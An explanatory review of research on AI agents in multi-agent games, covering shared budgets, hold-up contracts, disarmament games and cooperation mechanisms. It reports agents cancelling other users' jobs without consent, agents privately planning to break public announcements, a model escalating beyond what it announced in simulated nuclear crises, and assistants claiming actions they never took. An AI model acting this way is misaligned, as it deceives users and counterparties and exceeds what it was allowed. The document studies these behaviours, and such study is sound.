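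The gap between a single agent and a team was largest for the computing budget, which was too small for all the users' jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, but a team of Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved only 30%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. The gap was smaller for the code queue, where a single Opus 5 agent achieved 92% and a team achieved 81%.

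Many of the agents did nothing instead of fighting over the budget. As teams grew from four to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted dropped from 66% to 10%. Larger teams also lost value by spending the budget on work they never finished, which looks more like overuse. The study doesn't calculate whether each agent could have done better for its own user, so we can't apply the equilibrium test as cleanly here as in the road example.

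GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent roughly four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. This interference is bad for the user who loses the job, but Paliskara and colleagues found that runs with interference usually scored higher overall than runs of the same scenario without it, perhaps because it freed the budget for more valuable work.

Better instructions often solved the problem. At the clinic, where urgent patients needed appointments on a full calendar, the Opus 5 team booked them in about 70% of cases. When the researchers told the agents to insist on a same-day appointment, act on what they heard from other callers and book before ending the call, the success rate rose to 95%, compared with 84% for a single agent without these instructions.

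The researchers also tried taking options away. In the scenarios with group orders and bookings, agents often completed the purchase before reading a message about what another user wanted. The researchers reran failed cases and allowed only one lead agent to complete the purchase. With Opus 5, the agents honoured the user's request in 47% of these reruns, compared with 46% with no restriction. Blocking the purchase until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73%.

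With the computing budget, teams did better when only a lead agent had the tools for changing jobs. They also did better when the lead could only give advice and everyone kept their tools, so the improvement didn't depend on removing options.

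## Do AI agents lose out because others anticipate what they could do?

Losses from anticipation can be harder to observe than overcrowding, since they may consist of deals nobody makes or rules someone changes in advance. To detect them, an experimenter has to change what an agent could do and see how everyone else responds.

### A model that nobody uses

Shapira and colleagues did this by calculation, using a public collection of 80,100 simulated games between 13 language models. In some games, two sides divide a sum that loses value with every round of delay. In others, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price, or a seller who knows a product's quality tries to persuade a buyer to purchase it.

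The researchers used these results to build a larger game in which Alice and Bob each pick a language model to act for them, and a regulator picks the rules, such as how long they can bargain. For any list of available models, the researchers worked out which ones Alice and Bob would pick in equilibrium under each set of rules, and which rules would then best serve the regulator's goal. They then repeated the analysis with one more model available to both sides.

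In one example, the regulator wants a fair division. An equal split scores 1 for fairness, and a 55–45 split still scores 0.99. Alice and Bob can first choose from four models, and then Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro is added.

| | Alice's model | Bob's model | Fairness | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
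| After it, old rules | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.976 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| After it, new rules | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.990 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Under the old rules, neither side knows how patient the other is. Alice would switch to the new model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Bob's payoff would drop by a fifth. The regulator foresees the fall in fairness and changes the rules so that each side knows the other's patience. Alice and Bob then both choose older models. Although nobody uses Gemini 1.5 Pro, Alice ends up 0.03 better off than before its release and Bob 0.04 worse off.

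Shapira and colleagues call this the Poisoned Apple effect. They repeated the comparison for every possible list of models, which gave more than 50,000 releases for each type of game and each goal. Many releases helped one side and hurt the other. In up to about three in ten of these cases, the regulator changed the rules and neither side used the new model.

Letting the regulator also ban a model made the effect more common in all three types of game, whether the goal was fairness or efficiency. When the goal was fairness, the share of opposing payoff shifts that came from an unused model rose from 25.0% to 40.6% in bargaining and from 12.8% to 23.3% in haggling over a price.

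This happens because the regulator's best response to a new model may be to change the rules and ban a different model. With five models and eight possible sets of rules, the power to ban one model increases the number of possible policies from 8 to 48. The best policy after a release can then differ greatly from the best policy before it. In most settings, the effect eventually becomes rarer as the regulator gains the power to ban more models.

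However, the power to ban models can't lower the regulator's score on its own goal, because for any given list of models, the regulator can choose to ban nothing. The power can only make releases more likely to shift money between Alice and Bob without anyone using the new model.

### Whose option does the harm?

The example shows that an option can change payoffs just because someone expects an agent to use it. But neither agent is harmed by its own option. The regulator responds to what Alice would do with the new model, and Alice gains. Bob also has access to the model, but he wouldn't use it under the old rules, so the regulator isn't responding to his access.

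Bob's loss of 0.04 comes through the regulator's decision, but that decision reduces the harm to him. If the rules had stayed the same, Alice would have used the model and Bob would have lost 0.10 as a result.

We can't tell from the study how often a new model hurts the side that has it, because every release goes to both sides at once. Someone could find out by recalculating the equilibria from the same payoff data with the new model available only to Alice.

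More basically, no language model in the study anticipates a release. The models played the underlying games, but the researchers calculated how perfectly rational people and a perfectly informed regulator would choose between those games. The definition of the effect sets no minimum size for the payoff shifts, so some cases may be trivial. Most of the 13 models date from 2024 or early 2025, and Shapira and colleagues stress that their results don't show the effect happening in any real market.

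### Agents that foresee each other's moves

Language models do anticipate one another in a simpler setting. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play a supplier and a customer. The supplier can spend $8,000 to adapt a piece of equipment, which raises its value to the customer from $10,000 to $22,000. The equipment is worth nothing to anyone else, and a court can't check whether the supplier adapted it.

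The agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol and played 288 games under each type of contract. The human figures below come from an earlier laboratory experiment by Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars and follow from how the AI agents played.

| Contract | Human suppliers who adapted | AI suppliers who adapted | AI supplier's payoff | AI customer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
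| None: customer names a price afterwards | 41.5% | 0% | 0–1 | 9–10 |
| Customer must buy at 15 | 23.4% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Customer may buy at 15, or there is no sale | 90.9% | 100% | 7 | 7 |
| Customer may buy at 15 or name another price | 67.2% | 0% | 0–1 | 9–10 |

The contract that obliges the customer to buy at 15 has the same structure as the game in which a buyer refuses to pay a seller who could cheat. If the supplier had to adapt the equipment, both sides would get 7. But the supplier can skip the adaptation, save the 8 it would have cost, and still collect 15, leaving the customer with a loss of 5. Every AI customer refused to sign, so both sides got nothing.

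The supplier therefore loses 7 because of an option it never gets to use. This is a classic case of commitment-driven harm, with language models on both sides. However, the payoff of 7 was calculated, not observed, because the experiment had no version in which the supplier was forced to adapt.

The customers were right to be suspicious. In a follow-up, Yao and colleagues lowered the fixed price so that the equipment was worth buying even without the adaptation. Every customer then signed, and no supplier adapted the equipment.

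The last two contracts in the table differ only in whether the customer can name its own price. A customer with this extra option can wait until the supplier has spent the 8 and then offer almost nothing. All the AI suppliers foresaw this. One explained, "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt."

Here the customer, which owns the option, gains from having it. If the supplier still adapted the equipment, a customer that offered 1 would get 21 instead of 7, a direct effect of +14. The supplier's response reduces that gain by 12, leaving the customer with a net gain of 2. The supplier loses 6, so the two sides together get 10 instead of 14.

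The customer's gain depends on the contract price. Suppose it were 11 instead of 15. Without the extra option, the supplier would still adapt the equipment for a profit of 3, and the customer would get 11. With the option, the customer would again get 9 or 10, so the option would now hurt the customer. Yao and colleagues didn't test this version, but their agents' behaviour in the other games suggests this result.

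Several checks suggest that the agents were anticipating each other. Before play began, customers put the chance that the supplier would adapt at 99% on average under the contract where every supplier did, and at no more than 5% under the others. Customers who heard that the supplier had already adapted the equipment offered at most $1,000 for it, so the suppliers' fears were justified. The researchers also removed the instruction to maximise profit in three contracts, and no supplier's decision about whether to adapt changed.

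The agents might have remembered the textbook answer, since this is a well-known problem in economics. To test this, Yao and colleagues changed the numbers so that the customer would buy at the contract price even without the adaptation. A supplier that had only learned that such contracts protect investment would still have adapted the equipment, but none of the 48 suppliers did.

People did better than the AI agents in some of these games because they didn't follow the incentives as strictly. When customers could name their own price, two thirds of human suppliers took the risk of investing, whereas the AI suppliers never did. However, each game lasted one round, and its rules were fully spelled out. Agents that deal with each other repeatedly would have reputations to protect, which might make the same contracts work.

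### What changes when rivals know more

If the harm comes from rivals anticipating the option, hiding it from them should prevent the harm. The ideal experiment would give one agent an option and vary only whether its rivals know about it. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with ten language models, but it varied what agents knew about one another's values and costs rather than their options.

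As in Schelling's house example, a seller that knows the most a buyer would pay has a reason to hold out for more.

In one experiment, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price. The highest bidder was paired with the seller asking the least, and they traded if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. Agents knew either only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, or the exact figures as well.

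Knowing the exact figures made some groups much worse off. Groups of Claude Opus 5.5 agents fell from 95% of the possible gains to 64%, and groups of Grok 4.7 agents fell from 97% to 62%. The agents demanded better prices, so buyers and sellers who could both have gained often failed to trade.

But more information didn't always do harm. In another experiment, two agents exchanged goods and learned either how the other ranked the goods or exactly how much it valued each one. Compared with rankings, exact values reduced the total gains of GPT-6 Sol agents from 98% to 91% of the maximum, but raised those of Claude Sonnet 5 agents from 72% to 86%. Some agents used the information to find better trades, while others used it to claim a larger share.

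Erdogan and colleagues revealed both sides' figures at once, so we can't tell how much an agent loses when only its own limit becomes known. Researchers could run a cleaner test with the supplier game by giving every customer the option to name its own price but telling only half of the suppliers. If the uninformed suppliers still adapted the equipment, the difference between the two groups would measure the effect of anticipation alone.

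The agents might also foresee less in a longer interaction. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that agents negotiating over several issues could say what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use this knowledge. When only one side had information about the other, the informed side often gave up more for less in return. So an agent that plays a three-move game perfectly may still fail to use what it knows about a rival in a long negotiation.

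### Attacking out of fear

Anticipation could also lead agents to attack each other, as in the game where two players each choose to wait or strike. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had pairs of AI agents play a repeated version that ended as soon as either attacked. The agents didn't know how many rounds there would be. At least one agent attacked in 52 of 80 games, and 51 of those games ended in the first round.

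Chupilkin also recorded the agents' written reasoning. Some argued that only attacking would be sure to avoid the worst outcome, which was to do nothing while the other attacked. About 28% of the explanations were mainly about this kind of precaution, and about 51% were about keeping up cooperation. We can't infer from these shares why agents attacked, because a peaceful game produced 20 explanations and a game with an immediate attack produced only two.

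The payoffs also make it hard to tell whether agents attacked out of fear or greed, because they learned that attacking a peaceful rival was better than mutual peace. Isolating fear would require ranking mutual peace above a successful attack and counting how many agents still attacked.

Letting the agents exchange public messages reduced the number of games with an attack from 52 to 34. All of the improvement came from mutual attacks, which fell from 27 to 7, while one-sided attacks rose slightly from 25 to 27. First-round attacks fell from 51 to 33, even though agents sent each message along with their move and a rival could only read it in the next round. The prospect of talking seems to have made agents more peaceful before they had read any messages.

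### Can agents believe each other's promises?

A supplier that could convincingly promise to adapt the equipment would easily find customers. So how much agents lose when others anticipate their actions depends partly on whether others can believe what the agents say.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Lie* with three language models in six games. Groups of five agents played ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

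| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0%, when the reward depends on the group's lowest effort | 61.9%, when one agent must pay a cost to save the group |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3%, in the same game as Claude's lowest | 96.7%, when diners split a restaurant bill |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2%, when agents fish from a shared lake | 98.6%, when a bar is only fun if fewer than half the group go |

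So a model's honesty in one game is weak evidence of its honesty in another. In the games with the most broken announcements, the agents usually planned the deviation from the start. Over 90% of the time, an agent's private plan described a different action from the one it then announced.

Breaking an announcement doesn't always do harm. In the restaurant game, diners who split the bill can order cheap or expensive meals. Everyone gets 3 if they all order cheaply and 2 if they all order expensively, but each diner gains by ordering expensively. Llama agents broke their word 98.4% of the time, yet averaged 2.99, because they announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones. GPT agents broke their word almost as often, but they ordered expensive meals and got 2.

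Honesty doesn't guarantee a good result either. In mixed groups of Claude and GPT agents, both models began by promising cheap meals and ordering expensive ones. By the fourth round they were announcing their expensive orders truthfully. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, but their payoffs stayed at 2. They had become predictable, but they still had no way to commit to the cheap meals that would have given everyone 3.

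Agents that trusted the others' announcements lost the most. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The Llama agent tended to order cheaply when the others said they would, and the others then ordered expensively. Letting it speak last, after hearing everyone else's promises, lowered its average to −0.10. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten.

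The Llama agent loses because it wrongly trusts others, unlike the supplier, which loses because customers rightly distrust it. Agents that learn to distrust announcements can avoid this mistake, but they will also disbelieve a partner that means what it says.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a related study by the same team, found that nine models broke public promises in about 57% of scenarios in one-shot games. Most of the models usually broke them without mentioning this in their reasoning. An agent that doesn't notice it has made a promise is unlikely to treat it as binding, even if it generally values honesty.

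An agent's good record when stakes are low can also mislead rivals into trusting it when stakes are high. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played leaders in simulated nuclear crises and announced each move before making it. A Claude model's announcements were reliable while the stakes were low. Once the crisis reached the nuclear level, 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones were more aggressive than announced.

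### Promises an agent has no means to keep

Even an agent with no reason to lie can make a worthless promise. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that promise to do something later, such as send a reminder tomorrow morning. An assistant that runs only when the user sends a message and has no scheduling tool can't send that reminder.

They gave 293 requests of this kind to four fairly small open-weight models, without tools and without telling them what they could do after the conversation. In 45.9% of their responses, the models either made a promise they couldn't keep or claimed to have done something they hadn't. The automated checker sometimes flagged acceptable answers, but the rate is still at least 31.5% after correcting for this. GPT-6.1 Sol usually said openly that it couldn't do what the user asked, so only 4.4% of its responses had these failures.

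Giving the small models a scheduling tool reduced their failure rate to 14.8%. But in about 8% of the cases where a promise required a tool, they made the promise without using one. Telling the models what they could and couldn't do helped when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had the scheduling tool.

These promises were to users, so the study doesn't show how rival agents would respond. But it suggests that a partner should check more than an agent's intentions. For instance, before relying on a promise to deliver goods next week, the partner would need to know that the agent will still be running then and has the tools to place the order. Tang and colleagues point out that one can often check this from the agent's setup when it makes the promise, but can't check in the same way whether the agent will later choose to break it.

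### The risks of stronger commitments

The obvious remedy is to make promises binding. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this would help in some situations but be dangerous in others.

AI agents will probably receive little trust by default, because they can deceive people and hide what they are doing, and their owners can deploy them remotely and delete them easily. Many worthwhile deals could therefore fail to happen. But software also makes new kinds of commitment possible. For example, an AI system might prove that it will erase confidential information after a negotiation, which a person can't do.

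Agents could also, in principle, read each other's code or run copies of each other to see how they behave. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), simple programs cooperated more when they could see more of each other's code. Such cooperation would help a supplier and a customer who want to trade, but it could also help two firms keep prices high.

The main warning from Hammond and colleagues is that an agent that can make credible promises can probably make credible threats too. They give the example of ransomware, where criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Victims have little reason to pay if they doubt they will get their files back. An attacker that could credibly commit to restoring the files would therefore earn more.

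An agent can also bind itself to something it later regrets. Hammond and colleagues mention the restaurant chain Red Lobster, whose bankruptcy some people blamed on its offer of unlimited shrimp. A higher-stakes example is Perimeter, an automated system the Soviet Union built during the Cold War to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if its leaders were dead. Such a system deters attacks because it is hard to stop, but being hard to stop also makes a false alarm more dangerous.

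Keeping a person in charge doesn't fully solve this. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board. The system's operators had a minute to override it but trusted it. Safety also conflicts with credibility, because a threat may be believable only if nobody can call it off. That gives governments and firms a reason to hand such decisions to AI agents. If several of them rush to commit first, they may be bound to incompatible demands.

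Hammond and colleagues propose restricting where agents can make binding commitments, and giving agents unique identifiers so that they can build reputations. They also suggest designing agents that can renegotiate their commitments fairly when circumstances change. This would reduce the danger of rigid commitments, but it could also discourage investment. In the supplier game, the right to renegotiate let the customer offer almost nothing once the supplier had paid for the adaptation, and no AI supplier invested under that contract. To protect the supplier, the contract would have to allow renegotiation after an unforeseen event, for example, but not whenever the customer could profit from it.

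## When does it help to give up an option alone, and when must everyone give it up?

An agent can end commitment-driven harm alone by visibly giving up its option, as the seller could by making cheating impossible. Externality-driven harm, as with the prisoners, ends only if the others give up the option too. If they do this one at a time, whoever goes first can still be harmed by the rest until they follow, and they may prefer not to.

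### Taking turns to disarm

*Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017) models this problem as a two-stage game. In the first stage, two players take turns either permanently giving up some of their actions or calling a halt. After a halt, both players choose simultaneously from their remaining actions. Two countries might reduce their arsenals this way, or two companies might sign a series of agreements about patents they could use against each other.

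The paper's main example adds a third action, called Painful, to a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 plays Painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0.1, 0 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **Player 1 plays Painful** | 0, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Defecting is the best choice whatever the other player does, so both defect and get 1. They can reach 3 each in two steps:

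1. Player 1 gives up defecting. If player 2 called a halt now, it would defect, and player 1 would respond with Painful to get 0.5 instead of 0. Both would get 0.5.
2. Player 2 gives up defecting. Cooperating is now the best choice for both players, so each gets 3.

Player 1 would lose half its payoff if player 2 didn't follow. But player 2 follows, because it gets 3 by disarming and only 0.5 by stopping.

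This works because Painful is available, even though nobody ends up using it. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, player 2 would get 4 by continuing to defect after player 1 had given up defecting, so player 1 would never give it up first. Player 1 needs a way to punish player 2 for refusing to follow. The prisoners in the three-round game likewise gave up the tempting option but kept the threat.

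Finding such a sequence can be very hard in a larger game. Deng and Conitzer prove that deciding whether any sequence leads to a given outcome is NP-complete, even with only three rounds of disarmament. A proposed sequence is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every large game. One difficulty shown in the proof is that the first player must keep enough threats to punish the other for giving in to any remaining temptation, but not so many that it could do better by ending the disarmament and using them. A player with 40 actions has about a trillion possible sets of actions to keep.

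### Disarming by degrees

Players in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma can still disarm if they do it gradually. Suppose each player can lower its maximum probability of defecting. For example, if 30% of days are cloudy and a player makes itself unable to defect on those days, it can defect at most 70% of the time. The probability could also represent the share of its resources a player can use aggressively.

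Take the payoffs above without Painful. If player 1's limit is p and player 2's is q, both defect as often as they can, and player 1 gets

3 + p − 3q

Player 1 gains 1 from its own ability to defect and loses 3 from player 2's. The table shows what happens if the players take turns halving their limits.

| Step | Player 1's limit | Player 2's limit | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
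| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 1 halves its limit | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Player 2 halves its limit | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| Player 1 halves its limit | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| Player 2 halves its limit | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Each step lowers the payoff of the player who takes it, so it is worth taking only if the other player will continue. If both knew which step was the last, the player due to take it would refuse. The other player would then refuse the step before it, and so on back to the first. Deng and Conitzer solve this by having a weighted coin toss after every step decide whether disarmament ends there. When each step halves a limit, their formula allows the chance of ending to be as high as one in three. The smaller the chance, the closer both players' expected payoffs get to 3.

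They also prove that if the game can produce a pair of payoffs that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself, then gradual disarmament has an equilibrium in which each player gets at least its payoff from that pair. Such results, known as folk theorems, usually require players to repeat a game indefinitely, but here they play it only once.

Partial disarmament can be better for the players than complete disarmament. If defecting against a cooperator yields 12 instead of 4, the players do better by stopping when each can still defect half the time. Each then gets 4 on average, compared with 3 if neither could defect at all.

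### Giving up weapons instead of actions

A country usually gives up a weapon rather than a single action, which rules out every plan that uses the weapon. Deng and Conitzer (2018), in *Disarmament Games with Resources*, give an example in which two players each have weapons x and y. Using x gains its owner 1 and costs the other player 2. Using y gains its owner nothing and also costs the other player 2. Without disarmament, the best equilibrium is for both to use only x, which leaves each with −1. They can reach 0 as follows:

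1. Player 1 gives up x but keeps y.
2. Player 2 gives up both weapons.
3. Player 1 gives up y.

Player 2 disarms because player 1 could otherwise use y to hold player 2's payoff to at most −1. Player 1 then has no reason to keep y, since using it gains nothing. A weapon like y is ideal to keep last because its owner can punish the other side with it but has no temptation to use it. If the players had only x, they could not disarm by giving up whole weapons, but they could by repeatedly destroying half of what they had left.

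When players can destroy weapons bit by bit, the folk theorem extends to any number of players, even if they can rely only on credible threats. Finding a schedule is again NP-complete if they have to give up whole weapons.

Deng and Conitzer note that there is always an equilibrium in which nobody disarms, so players also need to expect the better equilibrium. They assume that players can see exactly what others have given up and that nobody can rearm. Both assumptions would be hard to satisfy for the AI capabilities that Patell and Guest discuss, because rivals would have to rule out secret systems.

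### Promises that are safe however the game is played

Giving up an option may also change how the players play the rest of the game, and that change is hard to predict if there are several equilibria. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for promises that avoid this problem because they are safe Pareto improvements. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off, however they would have played the original, and makes someone better off in at least one case.

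This example is adapted from one of theirs. Two firms want to build a product using firm 2's technology, and each has to choose one of two technical standards, A or B. Firm 1 can copy the technology without permission or use only what firm 2 shares. Where three pairs of payoffs appear, the first is for both firms choosing A, the second for both choosing B, and the third for the firms choosing different standards.

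| | Firm 2 guards its technology | Firm 2 shares its technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 copies** | 4, 2 or 2, 4 or 1, 1 | 6, 0 |
| **Firm 1 doesn't copy** | 0, 0 | 5, 3 or 3, 5 or 2, 2 |

Whatever firm 2 does, firm 1 does better by copying, so firm 2 guards its technology. We can't tell which standards the firms will choose. But if firm 1 gives up copying, firm 2 does better by sharing, and both firms gain 1 in all three cases. Firm 1 can therefore remove the harm alone, without knowing which case it is in.

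The guarantee depends on two assumptions. One is that players never choose an action that is worse than another action no matter what the other players do, and that removing such actions doesn't affect their choices. The other is that players treat two games alike if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. Without the second assumption, giving up copying might lead the firms to switch from standard A to standard B, which would lower firm 1's payoff from 4 to 3.

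Anyone who sees what firm 1 did can tell whether it kept its promise, so a court could enforce the promise, or firm 1 could lose its reputation by breaking it. In earlier proposals for safe Pareto improvements, players sent representatives with altered goals, which others could check only by examining how a representative makes its decisions.

In large games, promises of this kind are hard to find. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that deciding whether a game has any is NP-complete, even if only one of two players gives anything up. Even checking a proposed promise can be as hard as deciding whether two networks are identical apart from their labels, because we may have to recognise the remaining game as a copy of the original with higher payoffs and its actions in a different order.

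Some agreements that everyone joins are easier to find. In another example, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway and will go to war if both send their navies. They could instead write their moves on paper and agree in advance how to carry out each result. For instance, if both write "navy", they hold a lottery between war and joint control. A computer can efficiently decide whether a game allows a suitable agreement of this type, but neither country can make one alone.

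### Promises that depend on other promises

Neither prisoner has to go first if each makes a promise that depends on the other's. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) credits this idea to a 2010 paper by Kalai and three co-authors. Suppose one prisoner commits to staying silent if her partner makes the same commitment, and to confessing otherwise. Her partner gets 3 if he joins her and at most 2 if he doesn't. If she had committed to silence unconditionally, he would have gotten 4 by confessing. The conditional promise also protects her, since she still gets 2 if he doesn't join.

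Both harms persist when agents lack some way to commit, but they require different kinds of promise. The seller needs a promise about her own behaviour, which she can make without anyone's cooperation, while the prisoners need promises that depend on each other's. Once such conditional promises are possible, a prisoner's option to confess becomes useful to her, because it gives her partner a reason to join the agreement.

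Conditional promises are also harder to set up because each one refers to the other, so the players need some way to end the loop. One approach is to let programs read each other's code.

Zhu and colleagues trained small learning programs to use a simpler procedure. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees what the others have proposed, and accepts or rejects the combined plan. If everyone accepts, the plan is binding. Otherwise, each agent acts freely.

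In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation. Without an agreement, their probability of cooperating fell to zero. They also learned to accept plans in which only they defected and to reject plans in which only their partner defected, so they hadn't become altruistic.

In each round of another game, an agent could give up 1 so that the other gained 2. No plan for a single round benefited both, but agents that could commit to several rounds at once learned to take turns, which earns each of them 0.5 per round on average.

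The procedure also worked in a public goods game with up to ten agents, who accepted more than 99% of joint plans. But training in that game penalised agents for proposing plans that would leave anyone worse off than they would be without an agreement, so self-interest alone doesn't explain the result. The simulation enforced every agreement, so these experiments don't show whether agents would keep promises they could break.

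### How language models use these mechanisms

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested ways of encouraging cooperation that leave all of the original actions available. They told language models to maximise their own points in four games, either without help or with one of these mechanisms:

- **Repetition:** the same agents keep playing, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and can see the last three rounds.
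- **Reputation:** partners change every round, but agents can see their partners' recent actions. A fuller version also shows how those partners' earlier partners behaved.
- **Mediator:** agents propose and vote on a mediator that acts for anyone who delegates to it. It can, for example, cooperate only if everyone delegates.
- **Contract:** agents propose and vote on payments that depend on what each of them does.

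The table shows average payoffs when the models play against one another. A score of 0 is the payoff when everyone acts selfishly, and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 11 | 14 | 9 | 13 | −13 | 9 |
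| Repetition | 59 | 62 | 59 | 63 | 65 | 50 | 54 |
| Reputation | 32 | 38 | 33 | 28 | 20 | 34 | 40 |
| Fuller reputation | 23 | 27 | 28 | 15 | 9 | 26 | 32 |
| Mediator | 70 | 86 | 76 | 87 | 85 | 24 | 58 |
| Contract | 80 | 56 | 83 | 106 | 114 | 45 | 78 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, almost always acted selfishly. These models often cooperated once a mechanism made cooperation worthwhile, and they usually explained their choices in terms of their own payoffs. The selfish option did much less harm when agents could make their cooperation depend on what others did.

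Scores above 100 are possible because contracts move payoffs between agents. Claude seems to have accepted some bad contracts. In the public goods game it averaged 0.85 with contracts, less than the 1 it would have gotten if nobody had cooperated. This figure is very uncertain, though, and each combination of models ran only three times. GPT-4o did badly with mediators partly because it sometimes chose at random whether to delegate, even when it correctly identified delegating as better.

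The researchers also simulated users switching to models that earned more. The average score rose to between 99 and 100 with repetition, mediators or contracts, but fell to 2 without a mechanism. Willis and colleagues found that imitation spreads selfishness, but these results suggest it can spread cooperation when the rules reward it.

### What a successful mechanism reveals

A mediator that cooperates only if everyone delegates works like a conditional promise. A contract can work like the toll on the bridge, by making agents pay for the harm they cause, or like the seller's deposit, which prevents harm from lost commitment. Repetition can help with either harm, since both a prisoner and a seller may behave better if their partner can punish them later. We therefore can't infer which harm was present from the success of these mechanisms.

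An unconditional promise by one player is more informative, but Tewolde and colleagues didn't test it. Under their payoffs, letting one player commit first would resolve the trust game, although they argue that it would resolve none of their four games. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to put more money into a business, and the business decides whether to share the returns. If both act selfishly, each gets 4. If the business alone gives up the option to keep everything, the investor does better by investing, and each gets 10.

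The table compares the four games. The second column is a new calculation of what happens to a player who keeps only the cooperative action while the others keep all of theirs. The other columns show how much each mechanism raised average payoffs, on the same scale as before.

| Game | Payoff before and after giving up the selfish option alone | Repetition | Reputation | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
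| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 → 0 | 77 | 41 | 83 | 84 |
| Public goods, three players | 1 → 0.5 | 33 | 17 | 47 | 88 |
| Traveler's Dilemma, claims from 2 to 5 | 2 → 2 | 36 | 4 | 67 | 71 |
| Trust game | Business: 4 → 10; investor: 4 → 0 | 89 | 67 | 81 | 78 |

Repetition and reputation worked best in the trust game, the only one where a single player could remove the harm by giving up an option. We might expect this, because only the business has to convince anyone that it will behave well. But the scoring also favours this game, because the two players' payoffs add up to 20 whenever the investor invests, even if the business keeps everything. A high score therefore doesn't show that the business shared.

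Reputation was the weakest mechanism overall. It can work like a promise only if others reward a good record, and these models mostly didn't. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

A more direct test would let one agent at a time publicly give up its selfish option. If the agents understood the games, the business would do so, while the investor, the prisoners and the public goods players would refuse.

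## How do numbers, visibility and predictability of agents shift the balance?

The business in the trust game gains by giving up its selfish option because a single investor sees it do so and responds. If there were thousands of businesses, or if the investor couldn't check what a business had given up, giving up the option might gain it nothing.

### Many agents

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that buyers in an online market know what share of the sellers can cheat, but not which ones. Each seller who can cheat does so and gains 1. To protect themselves, buyers pay every seller less, in proportion to that share. The price is 6 lower if all sellers can cheat and 3 lower if half can. With N sellers, each seller's ability to cheat therefore lowers the price by 6/N.

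| Number of sellers | Each seller's loss when all can cheat | Price cut caused by a seller's own option | Gain from giving it up alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.06 | −0.94 |

The option to cheat leaves each seller worse off by 5, however many sellers are in the market. For a lone seller, the harm is commitment-driven, and the seller can end it by giving up the option. With more than six sellers, a seller who gives up cheating alone loses more than it gains from the slightly higher price. Most of the loss of 5 then comes from other sellers' cheating, so the harm is externality-driven and only removing the option for all sellers ends it.

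Harm from use also adds up as the number of agents grows, which is why the free bridge helped 10 drivers but hurt 18. This assumes that whatever the agents share doesn't grow with their number. The effect wouldn't be the same in a city that doubled its roads along with its drivers.

The argument depends on buyers responding to the average across sellers. If buyers can check each seller's contract, each sale is again a two-player game, and a seller gains by giving up the option to cheat, however many competitors it has.

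An agent that is one of many can still influence the others and gain from committing first. In the earlier market, the profit per unit is 60 minus total output. With ten firms instead of two, each earns about 30 if all choose their output at once. If one firm can commit first, it produces 30 and earns 90, while the other nine produce 3 each. Commitment triples its profit, whereas with a single rival it raised the profit only from 400 to 450.

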